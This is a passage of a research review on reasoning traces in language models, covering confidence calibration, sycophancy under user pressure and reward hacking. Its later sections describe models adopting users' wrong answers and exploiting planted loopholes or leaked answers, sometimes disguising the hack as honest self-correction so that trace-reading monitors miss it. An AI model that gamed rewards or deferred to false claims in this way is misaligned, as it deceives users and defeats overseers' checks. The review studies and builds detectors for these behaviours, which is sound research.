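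Yoon and colleagues also tested adding reasoning instead of removing it, by giving three non-reasoning models three examples of R1-Distill-Qwen's traces to imitate. All three models became better calibrated on every measure and on both sets of factual questions. GLM-4's ECE on TriviaQA, for example, fell from 0.150 to 0.029. This is good evidence that the style of reasoning affects calibration, whatever the model's training. But the examples included hedging and were longer, besides considering alternatives, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of search.

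Longer reasoning alone does not seem to be enough to improve calibration, which did not reliably get better when the researchers added "Wait" to the end of finished traces and made the reasoning models continue.

### Longer thinking budgets

Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025), in *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, reached a more negative conclusion about extra thinking. They took 300 statements from reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, whose scientists label their findings with low, medium, high or very high confidence. Gemini 2.5 Flash predicted the label from each statement, with thinking budgets from zero to 24,576 tokens.

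The model overestimated the scientists' average confidence by 6 per cent with no thinking and by 21.3 per cent with 384 tokens of thinking. On a similar task about the evidence that various substances cause cancer, the overestimate grew from 15.6 to 35.6 per cent with 320 tokens. Accuracy on the climate statements started at 41.7 per cent, peaked at 45.0 per cent with a small budget, fell to 35.7 per cent at 768 tokens, and ended back at 41.7 per cent.

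The experiment measures how confident the model thinks the scientists were, not how confident it is in its own answer. A model could guess "high" for a statement labelled "medium" and be quite unsure of that guess. The upward bias is a failure for anyone using a model to judge scientific evidence, but it differs from the calibration that Yoon and colleagues measured. The thinking-budget results also come from a single model.

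In *Reasoning about Uncertainty*, Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini for answers and confidence at three depths of reasoning. On GPQA, deeper reasoning raised accuracy by 10.8 per cent and lowered the expected calibration error (ECE) by 5.5 per cent. On SimpleQA, which tests obscure facts, accuracy rose only slightly, while the ECE rose by much more than accuracy did.

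Mei and colleagues then looked only at questions the models got wrong at every depth. Accuracy on these questions is zero, so the ECE equals the average stated confidence. From the lowest to the highest depth, it rose by 7 percentage points for o3-mini and by 2 for Claude. Extra reasoning therefore made both models somewhat more confident in answers that remained wrong. Whether it improved calibration overall depended on how many other answers it corrected.

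Work on newer models mostly supports this mixed picture. ffrench-Constant and colleagues tested GPT-5 on 200 questions at three levels of reasoning effort. Its Brier score improved from 0.141 at low effort to 0.117 at standard, but was 0.121 at high. *FutureSim* (2026) had GPT-5.5 forecast world events at five levels of effort. Its probabilities were very poor with no reasoning, improved as effort increased, and levelled off after "high". In *QuantSightBench* (2026), models forecast quantities by giving a range that should contain the true value. More effort generally made the ranges more reliable, but it hardly helped GPT-5.1. *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026) also concludes that extra reasoning does not always help.

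In *Beyond Calibration*, Kale (2026) asked GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for their confidence before they attempted a problem and again after they solved it.

| Model and task | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, factual recall | 0.195 | 0.194 |
| GPT-5.4, mathematics | 0.381 | 0.315 |
| GPT-5.4, logic puzzles | 0.483 | 0.286 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, factual recall | 0.071 | 0.077 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, mathematics | 0.188 | 0.108 |
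| Claude Sonnet 4.6, logic puzzles | 0.341 | 0.472 |

Working through a problem usually improved the confidence estimate, but on logic puzzles it made Claude's estimate considerably worse. Claude's AUROC on the puzzles also fell, from 0.767 to 0.695.

These studies vary the amount of reasoning or compare confidence before and after it. None removes the alternatives from a trace, and no one appears to have repeated that experiment on a 2026 model. The studies show that longer reasoning does not reliably prevent overconfidence, which is consistent with what Yoon and colleagues themselves found when they forced models to continue reasoning.

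### The lock-in argument

*Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (Hiremath and Hiremath, 2026) proposes that reasoning could produce overconfidence through "hypothesis lock-in". This explanation has three premises.

1. The model draws a first hypothesis, *h*₀, at the start of its trace.
2. Every later word depends on *h*₀ and on the text so far, so the text increasingly favours *h*₀.
3. The model treats this consistency as a reason for confidence.

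In Hiremath and Hiremath's formal version, *C* is the share of words in the trace that support *h*₀, and stated confidence never falls as *C* rises. If each new word is at least as likely to support *h*₀ as the one before it, confidence should grow with the length of the trace. Accuracy stays the same, because it depends only on whether *h*₀ was right. If 70 per cent of first hypotheses are right and average confidence climbs from 70 to 95 per cent, the model becomes 25 points overconfident even though its answers are the same. Hiremath and Hiremath expect a little reasoning to correct surface errors before lock-in dominates, so they predict that the ECE will first fall and then rise as traces get longer.

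Their data do not fit this prediction. They gave Llama-3.1-8B, a small model not specially trained to reason, 47 trick questions with instructions to answer without reasoning or to reason briefly, step by step, or exhaustively. The average confidence in the table is calculated from the accuracy and gap they report.

| Reasoning | Accuracy | Average confidence | Gap | Reported ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
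| None | 0.461 | 0.954 | 0.493 | 0.044 |
| Light | 0.732 | 0.981 | 0.249 | 0.104 |
| Medium | 0.653 | 0.989 | 0.336 | 0.050 |
| Heavy | 0.739 | 0.984 | 0.245 | 0.015 |

The reported ECE follows an inverted U as reasoning increases and is lowest with the most reasoning. These values cannot be right, because ECE is never smaller than the gap between average confidence and accuracy, so the first value should be at least 0.493. That gap is about half as large with heavy reasoning as with none. Confidence stayed close to its ceiling, and most of the change came from accuracy, which is assumed to be fixed in the argument. Only 42 per cent of responses in the study contained a usable answer and confidence value, and Hiremath and Hiremath warn that a hesitant model may have been less likely to supply them.

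The argument could still be right about other models, so its premises need separate tests. Whether a model starts from a hypothesis depends on the task. In Datta and colleagues' experiments, most of Qwen3-4B's multiple-choice traces kept the same forced answer throughout, but most of its mathematics traces did not. Lock-in therefore describes the multiple-choice traces better.

Some evidence suggests that later text favours the answer a model already has. Althoubi found that Qwen3 models produced 43 to 65 per cent as many different answers to open-ended mathematics problems with reasoning turned on as with it off. Lock-in would produce this result, but so would a model reasoning its way to the same mistake each time.

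Models also recover from early errors more often than the argument implies. In *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive*, Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues (2026) looked at traces in which a judge model had found at least one reasoning failure. On MATH-500 problems, reasoning models still reached the right answer in 40.8 per cent of these traces, compared with 17.8 per cent for non-reasoning models. On a test of formal logic, reasoning models did so in 11.1 per cent and non-reasoning models in 24.5 per cent. These rates overstate recovery because lucky guesses, which are right by definition, count as reasoning failures.

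The premise that models treat consistency as confidence holds for the probability a model assigns to the words of its answer, but perhaps not for the confidence it reports when asked whether the answer is correct. *The Cost of Reasoning* (Welch, Konuk and Smith, 2026) compared these two measures in open-weight models that answer questions about images. With reasoning, the probability of the answer's words rose for right and wrong answers alike, and it rose more when the trace mentioned the answer more often.

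To test whether those mentions of the answer were responsible, Welch and colleagues replaced them with a blank and recalculated the probabilities. They scored how well the probabilities ranked right answers above wrong ones, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Qwen3-VL-8B scored 0.498 without reasoning and 0.141 with it. Blanking out the answer raised the score back to 0.475, while blanking out the same number of random words raised it only to 0.210. This is strong evidence that the probability of an answer partly reflects how well it fits the preceding text. In Althoubi's tests of Qwen3-8B, switching on reasoning turned a high answer probability from a sign of a right answer into a sign of a wrong one.

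Self-reported confidence, by contrast, did not rise systematically with reasoning and barely correlated with how often the answer appeared. Confidence was lower on longer traces by every measure. On all four benchmarks, self-reported confidence ranked right answers above wrong ones less reliably in a version of the model trained to reason than in the ordinary version.

Yoon and colleagues' results suggest that the lock-in argument may describe reasoning that follows one line better than reasoning that considers alternatives. When given edited traces that contained only support for the final answer, the model became overconfident, as the argument predicts. The original traces contained objections and rival answers, and calibration improved as they went on. However, the edited traces also lacked phrases of doubt, which could explain the difference.

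Stated confidence can change while the answer stays the same, so it differs from the premature confidence that Gai and colleagues measure by repeatedly forcing an answer. In one R1-Distill-Qwen trace from Yoon and colleagues, the question is which Athenian reformer set up the council of 500. The forced answer is Cleisthenes at every point, but stated confidence rises after a supporting fact, drops when Pericles is mentioned, and rises again when he is ruled out.

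### Backtracking as a warning the model can use

Traces with a high failed-step fraction are more often wrong, but removing failed branches from traces makes a model worse calibrated. These findings are compatible because failed branches are a sign of error, and a model needs such signs to lower its confidence when it is likely to be wrong.

Suppose a model answers 200 questions. In half of its traces it goes straight to an answer, and 90 per cent of those answers are right. In the other half it abandons at least one approach, and 50 per cent are right. If it states 90 per cent confidence every time, its ECE is 0.20 and its AUROC is 0.50. If it lowers its confidence to 50 per cent whenever it has abandoned an approach, its ECE falls to zero and AUROC rises to 0.74. Accuracy is 70 per cent in both cases, so the improvement comes entirely from using backtracking as a sign that an answer is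 more likely to be wrong. If backtracking were unrelated to errors, lowering confidence in this way would improve neither measure.

Question difficulty distorts tests of whether failed branches cause errors, but it is useful for calibration because a model should be less confident on hard questions. For calibration, it doesn't matter whether a failed branch damaged the answer or was only a sign that the question was hard.

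Nyandwi and colleagues had GPT-4o label 15,282 traces from 15 open-weight models with 3 to 9 billion parameters. Across all the text-only traces, answers were right 13.9 percentage points less often when the model expressed doubt. In a separate test, Qwen3-4B attempted each of 250 mathematics problems eight times, and the researchers compared attempts at the same problem. With reasoning on, accuracy was almost the same whether or not the model expressed doubt, so much of the original link probably arose because models express doubt more often on harder problems. Doubt can still help such a model judge which questions it is likely to get wrong, even if it helps little in choosing which attempt at a question to trust.

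Attempts that corrected an earlier step, however, were right 27 points more often than other attempts at the same problem. This can be consistent with the results on the failed-step fraction, because a quick repair counts as a self-correction but adds few abandoned steps. GPT-4o was also given the correct answer while labelling, which may have made it more likely to label a successful correction in traces that reached that answer. A well-calibrated model would have to distinguish a repair that solves the problem from a series of failed approaches.

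Training for reasoning does not guarantee that a model uses these signals. Nyandwi and colleagues' reasoning models expressed doubt three to seven times as often as their non-reasoning models, but were no more likely to express certainty that matched the strength of their reasoning, as judged by GPT-4o. On MATH-500, the two matched in 66.1 per cent of traces from the reasoning models and 67.9 per cent from the non-reasoning models. These models were much smaller than the main ones tested by Yoon and colleagues, who found that the calibration advantage of reasoning models grows with size.

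The signal is also missing when a model goes straight to a wrong answer, because there is no failed branch to lower its confidence. Mei and colleagues tried to correct for this by giving each trace to a fresh copy of the model, telling it to look for flaws, and asking for a new confidence estimate without letting it change the answer. DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini became better calibrated, especially on SimpleQA. Claude 3.7 Sonnet became more overconfident, and the share of its answers with a confidence of 90 to 95 per cent nearly doubled. Asking the models to reconsider without telling them to find flaws slightly raised the average ECE across the three.

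## Search shape and sycophancy

When a user suggests an answer before the model has worked one out, the model can treat the suggestion as a hypothesis to check against the question or as a constraint that its answer has to satisfy. Suppose the user in the train example adds, "I think it's 45 km/h." A model that checks this might write, "If the track is 60 km long, 120 km at 45 km/h would take two hours and 40 minutes, but the train takes three hours, so 45 is too high." If the model instead treats 45 as a constraint, it searches only for a reading of the question that makes 45 correct, and might write, "The user expects 45, so they must mean the simple average of 30 and 60."

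Islam, Okuyama and colleagues (2026) use this distinction to judge traces in *Talked Out of the Truth*. They asked five models, including GPT-5.4-Mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6, questions about images and kept those that each model answered correctly. They then asked these questions again with a user pressing for a wrong answer. Judge models counted the reasoning as sycophantic if it took the user's claim as a reason to change course instead of testing it against the image. When the user flatly stated the wrong answer, the models adopted it in 31 to 79 per cent of cases. The rates of sycophantic reasoning and sycophantic answers differed by only 1.4 percentage points on average, but the judges saw both the reasoning and the answers, which may have made their labels more alike.

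### Measuring the effect of one sentence

Duszenko tries to find the sentence at which a model gives in to a user's wrong suggestion. The questions come from ARC, a collection of science exam questions. A wrong suggestion on its own rarely swayed the models, so Duszenko used Claude Opus 4.5 to write conversations that build up pressure first. In one, a student who has been lying awake over a biology exam asks which option correctly pairs a cell part with its function, and suggests that photosynthesis takes place in the cell membrane. The correct answer is that the nucleus controls the cell's activities.

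Researchers can rule out ignorance by keeping only questions that a model usually gets right without a suggestion, but this doesn't rule out every ordinary mistake. A model that is right six times in ten will sometimes choose the user's option without any pressure.

Duszenko then scores each sentence by resampling. If *p*ₖ is the share of correct endings among 20 continuations that start after the first *k* sentences, the importance of sentence *k* is

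importance(*k*) = *p*ₖ₋₁ − *p*ₖ.

If 16 of 20 continuations from before a sentence are correct and 4 of 20 from after it are correct, the sentence's importance is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. This is above the threshold of 0.5, so the sentence is a sycophantic anchor. A sentence with an importance of −0.5 or lower is a correct-reasoning anchor.

Duszenko tested four open-weight models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, but studied the number and position of anchors in only one, R1-Distill-Llama-8B. That analysis covered 101 sycophantic traces and 408 that reached the right answer despite the user. At least one anchor appeared in 87 per cent of the sycophantic traces, compared with 13 per cent of the correct ones. Sycophantic anchors were most common 5 to 15 per cent of the way through a trace, while correct-reasoning anchors had no such early peak. Duszenko concludes that sycophantic commitment happens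 early and depends on individual sentences, whereas correct reasoning builds up over many steps.

Claude Opus 4.5 also sorted the anchors by type. In 22 per cent, the model deferred to the user's answer, as in "The user thought it's A, and I agree because that's instinctive." In 41 per cent, the largest group, it gave a plausible but false reason. Some of the published examples look harmless, such as "Maybe I should double-check the solubility of sugar and salt." The instructions to Claude described every sentence as a point where the model gave in, and included no category for sentences where it did not.

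### Too many anchors

The number of anchors is hard to reconcile with the idea of a decisive sentence. Duszenko counted 1,462 sycophantic anchors, or about 14 for every sycophantic trace. By the formula, the share of correct endings can't fall by 50 percentage points more than twice unless it rises in between. A trace with 14 such falls would have to recover repeatedly, yet only 360 sentences in the whole collection raised the share by 50 points or more. The traces may swing back and forth, recovering mostly in smaller steps, in which case no single sentence commits the model to an answer. Or the count may include sentences that don't meet the threshold, which would cast doubt on the other results too. Grading errors may also have added false swings, because the 8-billion-parameter model judged its own answers from at most 500 characters of each.

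Part of the contrast between 87 and 13 per cent may follow from the definition. Suppose 18 of 20 continuations are right at the start. The share of right continuations can then rise by at most 0.1, so a trace that ends in the right answer can't contain a correct-reasoning anchor unless the share first falls. In a trace that ends in the user's answer, the share has to fall by 0.9, possibly in one step. A fairer comparison would use questions on which about half of the continuations are right at the start, so that the share could rise or fall by the same amount. The early peak has a similar problem, since a share that is already close to zero can't fall by another 0.5.

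### What the model favours before it reasons

Duszenko also trained linear probes to recognise anchors from a model's activations. The table gives the probes' balanced accuracy, the average of their accuracy on each class, so random guessing scores 50 per cent. The last two columns come from a separate test of how early the probes could detect sycophancy.

| Model | Sycophantic or correct anchor | Sycophantic anchor or neutral sentence | At the end of the prompt | At the end of the anchor |
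|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 84.6 | 77.5 | 55.1 | 72.9 |
| Falcon-H1R-7B | 79.3 | 75.5 | 66.7 | 78.4 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 76.1 | 73.2 | 63.2 | 74.1 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 73.8 | 76.9 | 68.3 | 76.8 |

The first column contains the main result of 74 to 85 per cent, but a monitor would mostly have to tell anchors from neutral sentences. If one sentence in five is an anchor and the probe is right three-quarters of the time on both kinds, 57 per cent of its alarms are false. The probes may also rely partly on recognising the conversation, because Duszenko does not report preventing sentences from the same trace from appearing in both the training and the test data.

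Duszenko infers from the probe's low accuracy at the end of the prompt that sycophancy develops during reasoning and that the prompt does not determine it. The prompt alone clearly doesn't determine the outcome, but in three of the four models, more than half of the probe's eventual margin over chance was present before the model wrote anything.

*Catching rationalization in the act* (Mirtaheri and Belkin, 2026) used a more flexible kind of probe. It tested Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-4B on multiple-choice questions with added hints, such as a remark that an expert favoured option A. Before a model began reasoning, the probes predicted whether it would switch to the hinted answer with an AUROC of 0.65 to 0.82. Some of this predictive power may come from detecting the answer the model would have given without the hint, since a model that already favours the hinted option can't switch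 to it. Even so, the results suggest that a model often leans towards or against the suggestion before it starts reasoning, though its reasoning can still overturn this.

The hint may also matter again late in the trace. Mirtaheri and Belkin trained probes to identify the hinted option from Qwen3-8B's activations, using only traces that never mentioned the hint. Accuracy was 99 per cent at the start, fell close to the chance level of 25 per cent in the middle, and rose to 95 per cent near the end. They interpret this as the model re-engaging with the hint as it approaches its answer. The model can still draw on the prompt throughout, so low accuracy in the middle doesn't mean it has lost access to the hint.

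In *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers*, Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026) tracked the activations of three small open-weight models through their reasoning traces. The activations moved steadily towards the sycophantic answer in traces that ended in one, and away from it in traces where reasoning corrected an initial bias. However, the researchers grouped the traces by final answer, so some movement towards that answer was bound to appear in each group.

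### Moving reasoning between prompts

Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, measured how much of a suggestion's effect passes through the written reasoning by moving traces from one prompt to another. They gave a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 academic questions with a professor's wrong suggestion. They picked 40 questions on which the suggestion made the wrong answer at least 10 percentage points more common. For each, they chose a trace that reached the wrong answer without mentioning the professor. They then removed the suggestion from the prompt, pasted in the trace up to each successive sentence, and let the model continue 100 times from each point.

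The wrong answer became more common, usually gradually, as Macar and colleagues pasted in more of the trace, which is evidence against a single decisive sentence. However, they used only traces that concealed the suggestion, whereas the word "user" was ten times as common in Duszenko's sycophantic anchors as in the correct-reasoning ones. Deference may happen suddenly when it is open and build up slowly when it is hidden.

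Islam and colleagues ran the reverse experiment, keeping the user's wrong claim in the prompt but replacing the model's sycophantic reasoning with the correct reasoning it had written without pressure. The three models they could test this way returned to the right answer in 79.2 per cent of cases on mathematics problems with figures, but in only 31.4 per cent on yes-or-no questions about pathology images.

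The written reasoning therefore influences the answer, much more on some tasks than on others. On the pathology questions, the models usually failed to return to the right answer even when their own correct reasoning was restored. The restored reasoning already led to the right answer, so a model that did return to it may have just repeated that reasoning's conclusion. The experiment does not test whether a wider search would have helped the model resist the user.

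### Whether more reasoning helps

If sycophancy came from too little search, more reasoning should reduce it. Feng, Chen and colleagues asked six models to answer either directly or after step-by-step reasoning. The table covers factual and mathematical questions that a model answered correctly without a suggestion. It gives the percentage on which the model switched to a wrong answer suggested by the user or by an authority, such as a Stanford professor.

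| Model | User, direct | User, reasoning | Authority, direct | Authority, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 8.1 | 17.2 | 16.0 | 25.1 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 21.9 | 14.5 | 50.4 | 23.3 |
| GPT-3.5 | 32.1 | 23.9 | 77.3 | 44.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50.5 | 25.1 | 50.7 | 18.4 |
| o3-mini | 5.5 | 1.3 | 21.8 | 11.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 38.3 | 8.2 | 83.9 | 20.7 |

Reasoning made five of the models less sycophantic, but it doubled the rate at which Claude 3.5 Sonnet adopted the user's suggestion. The comparison means less for o3-mini because it reasons internally even when asked to answer directly.

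Models trained to reason are not clearly less sycophantic than other models. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that they gave in to pressure in 17.3 per cent of cases, compared with 21.5 per cent for other models, but the difference was not statistically significant. Under pressure towards a false answer, accuracy fell by 7 percentage points for the reasoning model o3 and 3.5 for the non-reasoning GPT-4.1, and by 6 points for the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 and 7 for the non-reasoning DeepSeek-V3.

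The effect may depend on how certain the model's first answer is. *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions* (2026) found that when the first answer was correct, the effect of turning on reasoning varied by model. When the first answer was uncertain, reasoning made the models more likely to adopt the user's wrong belief, with rates reaching 56.1 per cent for Qwen and 39.8 per cent for Doubao.

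*Room to Reconsider* (Lee, 2026) varied how much a model could write to reason after a challenge. Four small models answered multiple-choice questions and then received the reply "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" They could write either a short response or one of up to 1,024 tokens before giving a final answer. Lee tested three pairings of a Qwen3 model and a question set at both lengths, with a short limit of 96 tokens. The table gives percentages, except for the change in accuracy, which is in percentage points.

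| Model and questions | Limit in tokens | Right answers abandoned | Wrong answers corrected | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, MMLU | 96 | 8.4 | 12.3 | −1.3 |
| Qwen3-4B, MMLU | 1,024 | 13.6 | 43.2 | +5.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, MMLU | 96 | 13.0 | 21.8 | −2.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, MMLU | 1,024 | 12.6 | 43.1 | +3.8 |
| Qwen3-4B, ARC | 96 | 3.6 | 21.3 | −0.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, ARC | 1,024 | 3.6 | 49.6 | +3.9 |

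More room mainly helped the models correct wrong answers. It did little to protect right ones, and Qwen3-4B abandoned more of them on MMLU. If a model gets a share *a* of the questions right at first, abandons a share *k* of its right answers and corrects a share *c* of its wrong ones, its accuracy changes by

(1 − *a*)*c* − *ak*.

For Qwen3-4B with long replies on MMLU, the change in accuracy is 0.34 × 0.432 − 0.66 × 0.136 = 0.057. The challenge raises accuracy only if *a* is below *c*/(*c* + *k*), which is 0.76 here. Counting only abandoned right answers would make Qwen3-4B look more sycophantic with long replies, even though its accuracy improved. The user in Lee's experiment never suggests another answer, so the experiment measures how models respond to doubt, not whether they adopt a user's suggestion. The Qwen3 models also ran with reasoning mode off and wrote their reasoning in the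 reply.

### Length and backtracking

The length of a trace is a poor indicator of whether it is sycophantic. Islam and colleagues found only weak correlations between length and sycophantic answers, and the direction varied by model and kind of pressure. They pooled different questions, so differences in difficulty could hide a relationship. But Feng, Chen and colleagues found that a biased prompt hardly changed the length or grammatical complexity of the reasoning.

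Hints seem to reduce backtracking. In Macar and colleagues' traces, the word "Wait" appeared 30 per cent less often when the prompt contained a hint. The questions were the same with and without the hint, so it probably caused the drop. This is consistent with the model treating the hint as a constraint and having less reason to reconsider. The drop doesn't show that reduced backtracking led to the wrong answers, since the hint could have caused both.

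Sycophantic traces can also change direction late. Feng, Chen and colleagues found that inconsistency was the most common flaw in sycophantic reasoning on questions with a correct answer. In these inconsistent traces, the text supports one answer, or none, and then abruptly concludes with the suggested one.

Lee tested whether abandoning a right answer and correcting a wrong one have a common source in a model's activations. Lee trained a probe to distinguish wrong answers that the model later corrected from those it kept. When replies were short, the same probe helped predict which right answers the model would abandon, which suggests a general tendency to change answers. When replies were long, the probe added nothing to a prediction based on the model's initial confidence.

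### Monitoring drift during reasoning

In *MONICA*, Hu, Yang and colleagues (2025) try to detect sycophancy while a model is still reasoning. They found it hard to distinguish sycophantic traces by their overall activations, because often only a few sentences were sycophantic. They therefore used a separate language model to extract such passages from the early, middle and late parts of traces, and trained probes on 2,000 sycophantic and 2,000 other examples built from them.

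As the model writes, the probes regularly give the latest stretch of text a "sycophantic drift score" from 0 to 1. When the score passes a threshold, the system adjusts the model's activations to suppress sycophancy, with stronger adjustments for higher scores. Unlike resampling, this method runs alongside a single trace.

Hu and colleagues tested three models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on 12 combinations of benchmark and misleading cue. Their system ranked first or second among five methods on 33 of 48 measures. When the cue was a user's suggestion, higher accuracy didn't always come with less sycophancy. On AIME mathematics problems, the system had the highest accuracy (43.8 per cent) but also adopted the user's wrong answer most often (13.7 per cent). A majority vote over five traces did so in only 4.6 per cent of cases. On MMLU, the two methods had almost the same accuracy, 42.7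 and 42.6 per cent, though voting required five times as many traces.

Suppressing sycophancy can also make a model less likely to correct its wrong answers. When Lee adjusted Qwen3-4B's activations strongly enough to stop it abandoning right answers, the share of wrong answers it corrected fell from 13.8 to 1.5 per cent, and its overall accuracy did not improve. Lee did not let the model reason before its final answer in this test, so the drop may be smaller when a model can reason first.

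## Search shape and reward hacking

A model that hacks its reward may copy an answer that has leaked into the prompt or exploit some other flaw in the scoring. The hacking is explicit if the reasoning trace mentions the exploit and implicit if it does not. A model may use the exploit immediately, without attempting the task, or only after an honest attempt has failed. The first pattern should appear in the trace as early commitment and the second as several failed branches before the exploit, so a monitor designed to detect one could miss the other.

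Many reward hacks are explicit in the reasoning trace. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) cites the *Reward Hacking Benchmark*'s finding that models wrote out a rationale in 72 per cent of hacking episodes. The models often presented the exploit as legitimate problem-solving, so an explicit hack is not necessarily labelled as cheating. Implicit hacks are harder to catch because the text may look like honest work.

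### Planted loopholes

Wang and colleagues developed TRACE (Truncated Reasoning AUC Evaluation), a method for detecting implicit hacking. To test it, they needed models that hack and a way to tell which responses were hacks, so they used reinforcement learning to train small models, mostly from the Qwen2.5 family, on tasks with planted loopholes.

| Task | Loophole in the prompt | Loophole in the scoring |
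|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | The correct answer, disguised as the problem's ID number | The checker accepts any negative number |
| Programming | A full solution, with instructions not to use it and to admit to cheating otherwise | The checker accepts any program containing the word "else" |

The researchers also trained comparison models on the same tasks without loopholes. They counted a model as hacking once it earned more reward than its comparison model. To label individual responses, they replaced the leaked answer with a wrong one and checked whether the model then failed. If the loophole was a flaw in the scoring, they regraded the response with a sound checker.

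The resulting traces can look like ordinary reasoning with mistakes. One question asks how many ways seven books can be arranged on a shelf under certain restrictions. The model writes that 2! × 2! × 3! × 4 is 48, which is the leaked answer, but the product is 96.

Another question concerns a horse that earns carrots by moving around a chessboard. The model calculates that the horse earns 128 carrots, pays 126 in rent and keeps 2. It then checks whether this is possible and finds that it is, yet concludes that the maximum is 0, the leaked answer. Wang and colleagues describe this as self-correction that masks the exploit and report that it does not happen without the leak. A count of backtracks would not distinguish it from a genuine correction.

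### The area under the reward curve

TRACE cuts a reasoning trace at several points, forces the model to answer at each one, and records the reward for each answer. In mathematics, the researchers sampled five answers at each cut and recorded the share that earned the reward. In programming, they sampled one program at each cut and recorded the share of tests it passed, or gave it full reward if it used the planted loophole. The TRACE score is the area under the curve of expected reward plotted against the share of the trace kept.

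With cuts at every fifth of the trace and straight lines between them, the area is

0.2 × (*r*₀/2 + *r*₂₀ + *r*₄₀ + *r*₆₀ + *r*₈₀ + *r*₁₀₀/2),

where *r*₂₀ is the expected reward after 20 per cent of the trace. These two curves are invented.

| | 0% | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate shortcut | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.93 |
| Honest solution | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.28 |

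The model that takes the shortcut could earn most of its reward before it writes anything, while the honest model needs nearly all of its reasoning to do the same.

Measuring agreement with the final answer can miss some exploits that measuring reward would catch. If the checker accepts any negative number, a model might answer −3 at one cut and −40 at the next. The model has settled on the exploit and earns the reward each time, even though its answer keeps changing.

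Wang and colleagues flag a response as suspicious if it scores higher than the model's average before reinforcement learning, when they assume the model doesn't hack.

### TRACE against a monitor that reads the trace

The researchers compared TRACE with language models that read the whole trace and judged whether it showed hacking. They report results as F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged responses that are hacks) and recall (the share of hacks that the method flags):

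F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

If a method flags 50 responses, 40 of which are hacks, and misses another 40 hacks, its precision is 0.8, its recall is 0.5 and its F1 is 0.62.

One test used responses from a single model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, trained with a loophole in every prompt. The model answered questions with and without the loophole. In mathematics, TRACE reached an F1 near 1.0, while a 72-billion-parameter monitor levelled off near 0.7. In programming, TRACE scored about 0.6 and a 32-billion-parameter monitor scored less than 0.1. The mathematics monitor relied mostly on logical errors in the trace, so it would probably also flag careless but honest work. In programming, the model justified the copied solutions well enough that its traces looked sound.

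Differences in question difficulty are unlikely to explain the success in mathematics. The honest group contained only questions that the model could solve without the leak, which were probably the easier ones. Easier questions should have raised the honest group's scores and made the two groups harder to separate.

TRACE also worked when only some of the mathematics questions had a loophole, with an F1 above 0.8. Trace length changed in much the same way during training whether or not the model learned to hack, while the TRACE score rose only in the hacking model.

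Wang and colleagues also used TRACE to look for an unknown loophole. They divided responses into two groups by score and asked a language model what distinguished them. The model correctly identified the ID numbers, but the published prompt includes the statement that hacking cases typically have hints at the beginning of the question, which gives away much of the answer.

### Easy questions and late hacks

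A high TRACE score means that the model could have earned its reward early, and hacking is only one possible reason. Models also tend to settle early on easy questions. An honest model that already knows the answer might have a curve of 0.8, 0.9, 1, 1, 1 and 1, with an area of 0.96, higher than the area for the invented shortcut.

The threshold therefore has to allow for difficulty. The original model's average score doesn't do this well, because some of its honest responses will score above the average unless all scores are equal. Honest training can also make a question easier for the model, so that it reaches the answer earlier. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, the honest model's score stayed flat or fell, but a stronger model might solve many of these problems with very little written reasoning. Wang and colleagues suggest calibrating the score on clean questions to correct for models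 that keep writing after they know the answer. Matching those questions for difficulty would address the wider problem of honest responses that reach the answer early.

TRACE also has difficulty with closed questions. Models trained on multiple-choice questions and on logic puzzles about truth-tellers and liars relied less on their traces, probably because they could guess from a short list of answers. TRACE also can't be used when there is no trace to cut, as happened when the 1.5-billion-parameter model, trained with one loophole in the scoring of programs, learned to skip its reasoning entirely.

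The opposite error occurs when a model finds a loophole only at the end of its trace. Its curve might then be 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 and 1, which gives an area of 0.10. This is well below the area for the honest solution, so TRACE would score the hack as especially effortful.

TRACE could still catch some hacks that look like a last resort. In one response, Qwen2.5-3B tries several pairs of whole numbers in an equation, finds that none works, and then answers −1, which the faulty checker accepts. But this model had learned in training that negative numbers earn a reward, so it might have given one at any point if forced to answer. TRACE misses a late hack only if the model could not, or would not, have used the loophole earlier. Penalising high TRACE scores in training could encourage late hacks of the kind it misses, as the researchers expect.

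### Whether the loophole is easier than the task

TRACE rests on the premise that exploiting a loophole takes less effort than solving the task. To test this, Wang and colleagues made the leaked answer harder to use. Instead of 12, for example, the prompt might give 3 × 3 + 3. With up to three arithmetic steps, Qwen2.5-7B took longer to learn the exploit but eventually earned almost the full reward. The researchers see this as support for their premise, and it does show that effort affects how quickly a model learns to hack. However, the arithmetic was probably still easier than the original problem, so the experiment does not show what happens when exploiting the loophole is harder than solving the task.

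Because the model had to write down the extra arithmetic, the 72-billion-parameter monitor could detect the hack, although it had struggled with the direct leak. The two methods may complement each other, since a loophole that needs no work gives an early reward though it leaves little evidence in the text, and work that delays the reward may leave evidence for a reader.

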